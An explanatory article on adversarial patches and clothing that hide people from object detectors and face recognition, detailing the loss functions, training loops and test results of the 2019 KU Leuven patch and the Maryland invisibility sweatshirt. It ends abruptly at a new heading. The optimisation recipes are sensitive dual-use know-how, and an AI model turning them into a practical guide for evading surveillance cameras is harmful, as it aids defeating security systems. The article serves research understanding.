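# Adversarial cloaks that hide people from object detectors and face recognition

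## How cameras detect and identify people

An adversarial cloak is a printed pattern, garment, accessory or altered photograph designed to stop a computer-vision system from detecting or identifying a person. A computer optimises the pattern by adjusting its colours step by step until a fixed detection or recognition model gives the wrong output. Older disguises came from human intuition. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) describe 3D-printed masks, LED glasses and wearable projectors that cast another face onto the wearer's, and judge that such designs usually work only against simple software. Optimised cloaks target the neural networks that came after that software. In 2016 researchers printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, in 2019 another team hid a person from a detector behind a cardboard patch, and by 2026 shoppers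 could buy clothing marketed on the same idea.

Physical cloaks are things a person wears or carries in front of the camera. Photo cloaks are small changes to a picture's pixels, made before its owner posts it. Both kinds act on the software behind the camera, which usually uses a person detector to find the people in an image and a separate face recognition system to match a face to a name.

### Finding a person in the frame

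A person detector takes an image and returns a box around each person, with a score for each box. Many cloaks target YOLOv2 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016, *YOLO9000*), the second version of a detector called "You Only Look Once", which processes a whole image in one pass. The network reduces a 416 × 416 pixel image to a 13 × 13 grid of cells. At each cell it starts from five template boxes of different shapes, which Redmon and Farhadi derived by clustering the boxes in their training images. Every image therefore gets 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, however many people it shows.

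For each candidate box the network computes how far to shift and stretch the template to fit whatever lies beneath it, how probable each class of object is, and an objectness score. Training pushes the objectness score towards

$$\Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}(\text{candidate box}, \text{object}),$$

so the score is high only where there is an object and the box fits it well. IoU, short for intersection over union, measures how closely two boxes coincide:

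$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area that } A \text{ and } B \text{ share}}{\text{area that } A \text{ and } B \text{ cover together}}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A box's score as a person is its objectness multiplied by its probability for the class "person", and a cloak can attack either factor.

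Later versions of YOLO score many more boxes. YOLOv4 uses three grids at once, the finest for small objects and the coarsest for large ones. Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022), in *YOLO*, counted (13² + 26² + 52²) × 3 = 10,647 boxes.

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which locates and classifies objects together. Faster R-CNN, the other common target of these attacks, has two stages. Its first network gives each candidate box an objectness score without naming the object, and its second classifies the contents of the high-scoring boxes (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019, *Making an Invisibility Cloak*). Both detectors cover the image densely with overlapping boxes, and this overlap is the main obstacle for a cloak.

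### Why lowering one score is not enough

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same person. It first discards every box that scores below the operator's detection threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. In the classical procedure, described in *FeatureNMS* (2020), NMS sorts the remaining boxes by score, keeps the highest, and works down the list, discarding each box whose IoU with a box already kept reaches a set limit, commonly 0.5.

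Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes cover one person. They score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61, and the detection threshold is 0.5. These numbers and the reduced scores in the table are invented.

| Boxes the cloak suppresses | Box A | Box B | Box C | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | One person, score 0.92 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.61 | One person, score 0.88 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | One person, score 0.61 |
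| A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Nobody |

Without a cloak, NMS keeps A and discards B and C as duplicates. If the cloak pushes A below the threshold, NMS keeps B instead, with a score almost as high as A's. Wu and colleagues say this is why detectors are harder to attack than image classifiers, which produce a single answer per image. To hide a person, a cloak has to keep every box that overlaps them below the threshold, and Wu and colleagues say there are usually hundreds or thousands. Designers therefore minimise either the highest score in the image or a sum over all the boxes.

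Limberg and colleagues found that few of those boxes score high at once. In YOLOv4, at most four grid cells, and usually only one or two, gave the same object a high confidence score. When they shifted the image by a few pixels, a neighbouring cell gave the high score instead. A cloak that suppressed only the boxes active in one frame would therefore fail as soon as the wearer took a step.

The box the detector keeps may also fit the person badly. Even without an attack, the top-scoring box is not always the best fit, according to the survey *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019). A cloak that removes the good boxes can leave one that covers only the legs.

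Some newer detectors don't use NMS. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of that detector, lists YOLOv10 from 2024 and YOLO26 as NMS-free, while *YOLO26* (2025) says YOLOv13 still depends on it. The NMS-free networks are trained to give each object a single box. They still score many candidates, so a cloak has to keep all of them under the threshold. A cloak optimised on an older detector may get quite different scores from these networks.

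### From a face to a name

Face recognition starts with its own detector, trained on faces. Software then aligns the cropped face by locating landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotating and scaling the image so that these points fall in standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes one influential training method. The network receives three photos, two of one person and one of somebody else, and training adjusts it until the embeddings of the matching pair are closer together than those of the mismatched pair by a fixed margin. After millions of such comparisons, photos of the same face have similar embeddings even when the lighting or expression differs.

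The last step is comparison with a gallery, the stored embeddings of people whose names the operator has. A common measure, which *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses to rank gallery entries, is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In a 2020 webinar for HDIAC, a US defence information centre, Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stressed that a face recognition system can recognise only people who have been enrolled. But galleries of enrolled faces can be very large, and Kim and colleagues cite a report of a database with 50 billion faces.

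Verification is a one-to-one comparison. A passport gate, for example, compares the traveller's face with the passport photo and accepts or rejects the match. Identification is a one-to-many search that compares a face with every entry in a gallery and returns the closest. Kim and colleagues divide identification into closed and open searches. A closed search assumes that the person is in the gallery and only ranks the candidates. An open search, such as a watchlist check, must also be able to return no match.

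How much a cloak must lower the similarity score depends on the threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested commercial algorithms on a gallery of 12 million people. When investigators review the candidates by eye, the threshold is effectively zero, and the best algorithms ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1 percent of searches with good portrait photos. Automatic systems have no reviewer, so they need a strict threshold to limit false alarms. When false alarms were limited to one per thousand searches for people outside the gallery, the best two algorithms missed 3 to 5 percent of the people in it. A cloak that lowers the score slightly may therefore prevent an automatic alert but still leave the wearer near the top of an investigator's candidate list.

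Video gives a face recognition system several chances to identify someone. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) illustrates its scoring with a clip of a woman named Marcia. The software loses track of her and finds her again, so it runs three searches. In the first two, another woman gets the top scores, 3.142 and 2.901, but both are below the threshold of 4.0. In the third, Marcia scores 4.498, and the clip counts as a correct identification. One good view is enough, much as one surviving box is enough for a person detector. Video systems also miss people who wear no cloak. In the NIST tests, the best miss rate in sports-arena footage fell from 24 to 3 percent between 2015 and 2024, but it was still 20 percent in news footage of celebrities, who often turn away from the camera.

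### Undetected or unidentified

A person can hide from the person detector, so the system doesn't register them, or from face recognition, so the system detects them but fails to identify them or identifies them as someone else. Nguyen and colleagues treat these as separate attacks with separate objectives. They also distinguish cloaks that cause any wrong answer from cloaks that cause a specific one, such as identifying the wearer as a particular other person.

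A shirt that defeats a person detector may not affect face recognition. Its designer optimised the pattern against the weights of one model, and the face detector and the embedding network are different models. Wu and colleagues also note that their patterns leave the face, hands and legs uncovered, so a face detector that scans the whole frame still has a clear view of the face. But if a system looks for faces only inside the boxes that its person detector returns, a shirt that removes the box also stops the face search. A shirt's designer can rarely find out which arrangement a given camera uses. Patterned glasses that spoil a face match leave the torso and legs in view, so a person detector can still count and follow the wearer.

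Cloaks also differ in when they act. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines evasion as changing the input to a model already in use, and poisoning as interfering with a model's training, for instance by altering the data it learns from. Adversarial patches, shirts and glasses are all evasion attacks. A photo cloak can be used for either. Submitting the altered photo as a search image is evasion. If a company collects the photo from the web and trains a model on it, the altered pixels may teach the model a wrong idea of that face, which is poisoning. Altering a photo does not affect a model that has already been trained on the original.

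### What the designer has to work with

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues write the classic version as a small change σ to an image x, such that a model h with the correct answer y satisfies

$$h(x+\sigma) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \sigma \rVert_p < \eta .$$

The limit η keeps the change too faint for a person to notice. Photo cloaks use a similar limit, but faint changes are lost when a pattern is printed and then captured by a camera, so physical cloaks drop the limit and instead confine a bold pattern to a bounded area, such as a patch or a shirt.

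The designer finds the pattern by computing the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to lower the model's score fastest, and then changing the pixels slightly in that direction. This calculation requires the model's weights. An attack is called white-box if the designer has the target model's weights and black-box if not. According to NIST, white-box attacks are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case, while black-box attacks are the most practical because they assume no inside knowledge. Some cases fall in between, such as when the designer has the architecture but not the weights.

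Someone who doesn't know which model a camera uses can optimise a cloak on a model they do have and hope that it also works on the camera's. A cloak transfers when it works against a model it was not optimised on, which happens often enough to matter. NIST describes single perturbations that disrupted several different image networks, and takes this as a sign that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. How well a cloak transfers varies widely between pairs of models, so a white-box result alone gives little idea of how the cloak will do against a shop's camera.

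### Optimising over random transformations

A pattern optimised on one flat image tends to fail once somebody prints it and walks about with it, because the camera then records it at another angle, size and brightness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. They do not ask for the altered image x′ to succeed as it stands. They ask for it to succeed on average over a collection T of random transformations t, such as rotations, rescalings, changes of brightness and camera noise:

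$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong class y_t the attacker has chosen. The second penalises visible difference from the original image x, with λ setting the balance. The average can't be computed exactly, so at each step the computer samples a few new transformations, applies them, and follows the gradient back through them to the pixels. For a person detector, the designer replaces the first term with the detector's scores for the patched image and minimises them, averaging over many photographs of people as well as transformations.

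Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. The classifier chose the attacker's target class 96.4 percent of the time and the correct class 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent correct for the unaltered images. They then included 3D rendering among the transformations and printed a turtle with a shell pattern designed to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

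The method covers only the conditions its designer includes. A cloak optimised for people facing the camera cannot be expected to work from the side. Athalye and colleagues found that withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a stronger change to the image, so robust cloaks tend to be conspicuous.

### Measuring whether a cloak works

Two figures recur in tests against person detectors. Average precision (AP) describes the detector. To compute it, a tester sorts all the boxes from all the test images by score and moves down the list, tracking recall r, the share of real people found so far, and precision p, the share of boxes so far that do contain a person. A box usually counts as correct when its IoU with the person's true outline box is at least 0.5. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

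$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

A perfect detector has an average precision (AP) of 1, or 100 percent, and a cloak works if it lowers AP. The calculation covers every score threshold, so nobody has to choose one. AP depends on how the boxes rank by score. If a cloak cut every person's score from 0.92 to 0.61, AP would not change unless some false boxes scored higher than 0.61. Covering part of a body with plain cardboard also lowers AP, so careful testers compare the cloak with a plain or random control pattern of the same size and credit the cloak only with the difference.

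Attack success rate (ASR) describes the cloak, and here a higher figure means that the cloak works better:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{test images in which the cloaked person counts as missed}}{\text{all test images}}$$

It is easier to interpret than AP but depends on a threshold. In the invented example above, a cloak that suppresses boxes A and B but leaves C at 0.61 fails at a threshold of 0.5 and succeeds at 0.7. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts a person as missed when no person box scoring above 0.5 has an IoU above 0.5 with the true one. Under that rule, the cloak succeeds if the detector's only confident box covers just the legs. Other teams use different cutoffs.

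## A printed patch that hid its holder from a person detector

In April 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé of KU Leuven, in Belgium, published *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, which presents a colourful square pattern, about 40 cm on each side, that made a person detector miss whoever held it in front of their body. They optimised the pattern against YOLOv2. Earlier teams had hidden stop signs from detectors in a similar way, but stop signs are easier to hide because they are always octagonal and usually red, and a designer can calculate exactly where a sticker will sit on them. People vary in clothing, build, skin colour and pose, they turn away from the camera, and their bodies have no consistent spot for a patch. Zhang and colleagues credit the KU Leuven team with the first printable patch against person detectors, and name several later teams that followed a similar procedure.

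### The training loop

The team used photographs from the INRIA Person dataset, which mostly shows full-length pedestrians and has 614 training and 288 test images, according to *DisPatch* (2025), a later paper on defences. They chose it over the larger MS COCO dataset because COCO's labels mark even a lone hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place for a patch. They ran YOLOv2 on the unaltered photographs and used its detections as the boxes around people.

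The patch starts as a square of random pixel values. The computer then repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs and paste a copy of the current patch on every person, always at the centre of the person's box.
2. Vary each copy at random. Rotate it by up to 20 degrees either way, enlarge or shrink it, add noise, and change its brightness and contrast.
3. Run YOLOv2 on the patched photographs and read off the scores of its candidate boxes.
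4. Compute the loss, a single number that is high when the detector still finds people or when the patch would print badly.
5. Send the gradient of the loss back through the detector and through the random changes to the patch, and shift each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Unlike ordinary training, this process keeps the network's weights frozen and changes only the patch. The second step applies Athalye and colleagues' expectation over transformation method to photographs of many different people instead of a single object.

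The fifth step needs a gradient for every operation between the patch and the score, including the rotation. Rotation makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones. If a pixel in the pasted copy is 70 percent one patch pixel and 30 percent its neighbour, the computer passes 70 percent of the gradient to the first and 30 percent to the second. All the copies come from one patch, so the computer adds up the gradients from the whole batch. A colour change that lowers the score for a man in a dark coat but raises it for most other people therefore doesn't last.

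Because the detector supplies the boxes, the method needs no human labelling and works on any collection of images. Thys and colleagues suggest that a patch optimised on footage from one scene would presumably work better there than a general patch, but they did not test this.

### The three parts of the loss

The loss adds a detection term, a smoothness term and a printing term:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

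The team set the weights α and β by trial. The detection term is the highest objectness score among the n candidate boxes in the photograph:

$$L_{\text{obj}} = \max(p_{\text{obj}1}, p_{\text{obj}2}, \dots, p_{\text{obj}n})$$

In the earlier invented example, three boxes on one person score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61. The term equals the highest score, 0.92, so the gradient acts on that box alone. Once its score drops below 0.88, the gradient acts on the second box instead. Over many steps, this lowers the score of every box that could replace the best one as the detection.

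The smoothness term is the total variation of the patch. For each pixel, in row i and column j, it takes the difference v from the pixel below and the difference h from the pixel to the right:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + h_{i,j}^2}, \qquad v_{i,j} = p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j}, \quad h_{i,j} = p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j}$$

On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a grey pixel of value 0.5 adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to the sum if the pixel below is 0.8 and the one to the right is 0.9. If those neighbours are 0.53 and 0.54, it adds only 0.05. A white pixel with two black neighbours adds 1.41. Minimising the sum removes fine speckle, which a camera a few metres away would blur into an even tone anyway, and leaves larger patches of colour with soft edges.

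The printing term is the non-printability score, which other researchers had devised for eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. A screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce, so the term measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour in a set C of printable ones:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p_{\text{patch}} \in P} \; \min_{c_{\text{print}} \in C} \lvert p_{\text{patch}} - c_{\text{print}} \rvert$$

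Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A patch pixel of 0.0 is 0.1 away from the nearest printable grey, a pixel of 0.45 is 0.05 away, and a pixel of 0.7 is 0.2 away. These distances add up to a score of 0.35, and a patch made only of printable greys would score 0. Real patches have three colour channels, so the distance is between colours instead of greys.

The pixel of 0.7 also shows a weakness of this term. It lies halfway between two printable greys, so a tiny change in its value decides which of them the term pulls it toward. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) dropped the term for this reason, and because a suitable weight for it was hard to choose.

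### Objectness, class score or both

A box's person score is the product of its objectness and its class probability, and a cloak can lower either one. The team therefore tried three versions of the detection term, which minimised the class probability, the objectness, or the product of the two.

Minimising the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, optimised on the product of the class and objectness scores, looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2, whose training data included teddy bears, detected it as one. Such a patch is less useful against a detector trained without teddy bears. Minimising objectness alone avoided the problem, because that score doesn't depend on what the object is.

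To compare the versions, Thys and colleagues pasted each patch onto the people in the INRIA test images, with the same placement and random changes as in training. They used a patch of random noise as a control.

| Patch | AP (%) | Recall at threshold 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random noise (control) | 94.02 | 87.14 |
| Minimises class score | 82.08 | 77.58 |
| Minimises objectness × class score | 42.8 | 39.31 |
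| Minimises objectness | 25.53 | 26.46 |

The objectness patch worked best. At a detection threshold of 0.4, the detector still found about 26 of every 100 people, against 87 with the noise patch. Covering the middle of the body with noise already lowered recall by 13 points, so the pattern itself accounts for about 61 points of the drop. The class-score patch lowered recall by less than 10 points more than the noise patch did.

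The team measured recall at a score threshold of 0.4, where the detector's precision and recall balanced on clean images, to estimate how many alarms a surveillance system would lose. The noise patch lowered this recall by more than twice as much as it lowered AP, because it pushed many people's scores below 0.4. AP cannot exceed the highest recall that a detector reaches at any threshold, so YOLOv2 could still find at least 94 percent of the people with the noise patch at some lower threshold.

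The scores in the first row are perfect because the team used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images as the reference boxes. The test therefore left out any person YOLOv2 missed in those images, and counted anything it mistook for a person, such as a lamp post, as one. The table gives the share of the detector's own detections that each patch removed. For comparison, an unattacked YOLOv3 scored 91 percent AP on INRIA in *DisPatch*, which did not use the detector's own output as the reference.

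Most of the people the detector still found had the patch off-centre on the body. Training had always placed the patch at the centre of the bounding box, so it was never optimised for other positions.

### The filmed test

The team then printed the patch and filmed people holding it. In the footage, YOLOv2 draws a box around a person without the patch but not around the person holding it. The team reported that the printed patch seems to work quite well in general and that holding it in the correct position seems quite important. They did not report the number of frames, the distances or a success rate.

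Their two-minute demonstration video includes an informal control. Synced's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2019) reports that the detector finds the person again when they turn the card to its blank side. The blank side covers just as much of the body, so in that clip at least, the pattern hid the person, not the covering.

The evidence on tilting is weaker. A ZDNet article reposted by the CCTV User Group (2019) says that the patch must face the camera at all times, and that the system quickly finds the person again if the angle changes or the patch is not clearly visible. The article is not fully reliable, since it wrongly says that the team made the patch by processing a photograph, when the optimiser started from random values. But there is good reason to expect the failure, because the training loop rotated the patch only within the plane of the image, like a picture hanging crooked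 on a wall, and never tilted it away from the camera. The team listed a wider range of transformations as future work.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured both effects on patches made by other methods. They put a printed patch in a fixed indoor scene with objects such as a cup and a tennis racket, and ran YOLOv3. The patch still worked when they tilted it up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but stopped working when they turned it more than about 20 degrees within the image plane. Its effect also faded as they moved it away from an object, although its designers meant it to work anywhere in the scene. A patch optimised for one position on the body probably tolerates less displacement.

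### Later tests of the method

The 2019 result was for one detector whose weights the team had. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and the team proposed optimising on several detectors at once. iHLS, in *Now You Can Bypass Camera Surveillance*, quoted Van Ranst as saying, "At the moment we also need to know which detector is in use." Less than a week after publication, a website was selling T-shirts printed with the patch. Synced quoted David Ha, a Google researcher, who pointed out that the shirts would be useless against any system not running a variant of YOLOv2. Wu and colleagues published the first systematic test across detectors later that year.

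The 2019 method works on newer detectors if the designer optimises a new patch for each one. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method on the INRIA images, again with the detector's clean output as the reference. The 2019 method cut AP to 16.24 percent on YOLOv8, 15.78 percent on YOLOv9 and 39.41 percent on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv2 it cut AP to 5.66 percent, far below the 25.53 percent in the original paper. A difference in patch size could explain a gap that large. In *DisPatch*, a patch whose height was 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box lowered YOLOv3's AP from 91 to about 50 percent, and one 0.3 times the diagonal lowered it to less than 10 percent.

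These tests all pasted the patch onto photographs. Xu and colleagues reran the KU Leuven code on their own videos, printed the resulting patch on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. At a detection threshold of 0.7, the shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 18 percent of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 14 percent. The 2019 loop had not allowed for wrinkles in fabric, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the patch works on flat cardboard held still.

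*DisPatch* reports much higher rates for a printed patch about 30 cm square, optimised separately for each detector and attached to a person. The patch succeeded against YOLOv3 in 99 percent of frames indoors, 80 percent in outdoor light and 100 percent in outdoor shadow, but in only 36 to 43 percent against Faster R-CNN. The counting rule was lenient, since a person counted as hidden unless a well-placed box scored above 0.9. In the three-box example, a patch that suppressed only the best box would count as a success even though it left another at 0.88, a score at which almost any real system would report the person.

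The method works worst when the camera can be anywhere. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tiled the patch over the clothes of a computer-generated body and rendered it in many poses and from many sides. The pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN made that detector miss the body in 2.7 percent of images and YOLOv9 miss it in 0.12 percent. With the same pattern, YOLOv8 missed the body in 48 percent of images, compared with 28 percent when the pattern was optimised on YOLOv8 itself. A white-box advantage would produce the opposite order. The comparison has no plain outfit as a control, so YOLOv8 might have missed the body in some of those images whatever clothes it wore.

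## The invisibility cloak sweatshirt

The KU Leuven team filmed their patch against one detector but did not count how often it worked. Later in 2019, Zuxuan Wu, Ser-Nam Lim, Larry Davis and Tom Goldstein, of the University of Maryland and Facebook AI, released a much larger set of tests. They optimised patterns on four person detectors and tested each pattern on the other detectors. They printed the best patterns on posters and sweatshirts and photographed people with them. They presented the work at the European Conference on Computer Vision in August 2020.

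The paper opens with a picture of a patterned pullover and a caption, written like a clothing catalogue, that advertises microfleece, a modern fit and patterns that evade "most common object detectors". The University of Maryland's project page, *Invisibility cloak* (2019), has the same caption. In tests, however, the sweatshirts hid their wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs and did poorly against other detectors.

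### A penalty for every candidate box

The training loop resembles the KU Leuven one, but the random changes to the patch also include shifts in position and shearing, which slants the patch sideways. The team wanted varied scenes, so they took 10,000 pictures of people from COCO, the dataset that Thys and colleagues had avoided.

The loss is different. Thys and colleagues lowered only the highest score in each photograph, whereas Wu and colleagues add up a penalty over all the candidate boxes:

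$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_{i} \max \{ S_i(R_{\theta}(I, P)) + 1,\; 0 \}^2$$

P is the patch, I is a training photograph, and R_θ pastes the patch onto the people in I with random changes θ. S_i is the detector's raw score for candidate box i, before conversion to a probability. The score is positive when the detector finds something in the box and negative when it does not. The team used the objectness score from the detector's first stage for Faster R-CNN and the strength of the "person" class for the YOLO detectors.

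Suppose a photograph has four candidate boxes with raw scores of 1.5, 0.2, −0.4 and −3.

| Raw score | Score + 1, or 0 if negative | Squared: share of the loss | Pull on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8.05 | |

The last column is the derivative of the squared term, which is how fast the loss falls as that box's score falls. It is about twice as large for the box at 1.5 as for the box at 0.2. The detector already rejects the box at −0.4, but the derivative there is still positive, which is useful because a change of light could push the score back over the cutoff of 0. For the box at −3, the derivative is zero. A patch has a limited number of pixels, and a colour that lowers one box's score may raise another's, so the team did not want to use any pixels on boxes that were already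 far below the cutoff.

The KU Leuven loss would lower only the score of the box at 1.5. In a photograph of five people, it targets whichever person the detector currently scores highest, while the summed loss targets all five at once.

Neither loss depends on where the boxes lie. Yan and colleagues argue that the detector can therefore recover, because the part of the network that positions the boxes still works and can support a valid detection. Their 2026 method adds a term that multiplies each box's score by its IoU with the person's true bounding box. A box with a score of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.9 contributes 0.54, and the patch can reduce this product by lowering the score or by pushing the box off the person. Displacing a box hides the person less well than removing it, since the operator still gets an alarm near the person.

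### Training on several detectors together

To make their patches transfer better, Wu and colleagues also tried lowering the scores of several detectors at once:

$$L_{\text{ens}}(P) = \sum_{j} L_{\text{obj}}^{(j)}(P)$$

Each term is the loss above, computed with detector j's scores. Training runs every patched photograph through all the detectors in the group and adds up their gradients. The team hoped that a pattern that works on two quite different networks would exploit something a third network shares.

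They could choose from four detectors, YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, R50-C4 and R50-FPN. Both Faster R-CNN versions extract visual features with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. R50-C4 proposes boxes from features at a single resolution, and R50-FPN uses features at several. The team also retrained all four detectors from scratch, which gave them four more networks with the same designs but different weights. They built three groups: YOLOv2 with R50-FPN, YOLOv2 with the retrained R50-FPN, and YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 with the retrained R50-FPN.

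### What a grey patch does on its own

The team pasted each patch onto people in photographs and measured AP in percent. Unlike in the KU Leuven test, AP on the untouched photographs is below 100, because the reference boxes are not the detector's own output.

| Patch on each person | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Random noise | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
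| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Crop of a painting by Seurat | 47.9 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 62.6 |
| Optimised on R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Optimised on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Optimised on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and retrained R50-FPN | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

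The YOLOv2 patch cuts AP on R50-FPN from 82.2 to 21.5, a drop of 60.7 points. A plain grey patch of the same size cuts it to 50.0, so covering part of the body accounts for 32.2 points, more than half of the drop, and the pattern accounts for the other 28.5. The split on R50-C4 is similar, with 32.8 points from covering and 24.8 from the pattern.

The grey patch lowers the YOLO detectors' scores less than the other detectors' scores, but the pattern lowers them more. On YOLOv2, the grey patch lowers the score by 15.6 points and the pattern lowers it by a further 37.3. On YOLOv3, the drops are 16.0 and a further 47.5 points, although the patterned patch was not optimised on YOLOv3.

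The pattern's measured effect depends on the control. Random noise covers the same area of the body as grey does, but it lowers AP on R50-FPN only to 59.8. The pattern lowers AP by 28.5 points more than grey does and by 38.3 points more than noise does. The KU Leuven test used only noise as a control, so it probably overstated its pattern's effect somewhat.

Other controls tested whether any busy or lifelike picture would work. The YOLOv2 patch looks like a crowd of people with umbrellas, so the team tested a crop of Georges Seurat's *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks similar to the human eye. It did slightly better than grey on the YOLO detectors and slightly worse on Faster R-CNN. The single colour that worked best against YOLOv2 was no better than grey. In their supplement, Wu and colleagues also test pictures of a cat and a dog, which left R50-FPN at 49.9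 and 48.2, and two adversarial patterns that other researchers had designed against image classifiers, which left it at 54.0 and 61.3. Both adversarial patterns were weaker than plain grey, so a pattern that makes a classifier name the wrong object evidently does little to stop a detector from finding a person.

### Transfer to other detectors

Patches optimised on the YOLO detectors worked well on Faster R-CNN, better than Faster R-CNN patches worked on YOLO. The patch optimised on R50-C4 lowered YOLOv3's AP to 57.6, only 8 points below the grey patch. The YOLOv2 patch even beat the Faster R-CNN models' own patches. It lowered R50-FPN's AP to 21.5, compared with 23.5 for the patch optimised on R50-FPN itself. Since one would expect the white-box patch to win, the result suggests that optimising on Faster R-CNN is harder. The team had to help the optimisation by shrinking the training images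 to a shortest side of 250 pixels, against 800 in the test.

Changing a detector's weights made little difference to the patches' effect. The YOLOv2 patch lowered AP to 7.5 on a retrained YOLOv2, compared with 10.7 on the network the team had used to train the patch. All the patches also lowered AP substantially on six other detectors, including FCOS, which proposes boxes differently, and versions with a 101-layer backbone.

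The patch trained against YOLOv2 alone lowered AP more than all three ensemble patches on six of the eight networks. The ensemble patches beat it when the team tested the two Faster R-CNN designs on photographs from two other datasets, Pascal VOC and INRIA. The team repeated the INRIA test on detectors it had trained on VOC instead of COCO, and the patches fooled these more easily than the COCO-trained ones. This test matters because most of the others used detectors and patches trained on the same COCO images.

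In a plain sum, a detector with higher scores or more candidate boxes contributes more to the total and so has more influence on the patch, which may explain part of the disappointment. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a correction. Each detector's loss gets a weight, and the weights start out equal. After each step, the computer lowers each weight in proportion to the derivative of the total loss with respect to that weight, which is the detector's own loss. If two detectors have weights of 0.5 and losses of 8 and 2, a step size of 0.01 takes the weights to 0.42 and 0.48, or 0.47 and 0.53 after rescaling them to add up to 1. However, a large loss can also mean that the patch has not yet beaten that detector, in which case the correction gives the detector less weight when it needs more.

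Other researchers changed the schedule or the optimiser. *UV-Attack* (2025) found that joint training on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 converged slowly, so it trained on Faster R-CNN alone for 300 passes through the data, then on both for another 20. The resulting pattern lowered accuracy more than the alternatives did on five of six detectors. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports a method that beat the plain summed loss over YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 by 20 percent on average across eight detectors.

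When a patch is trained on a single detector, the choice of detector also matters. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) found in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* that patches trained on larger models transferred better than those trained on smaller ones. In the Maryland tests, the best patch came from YOLOv2, which had the lowest AP of the four detectors on clean pictures. A detector's quality is therefore a poor guide to how well patches trained on it work.

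### Patches for buses and horses

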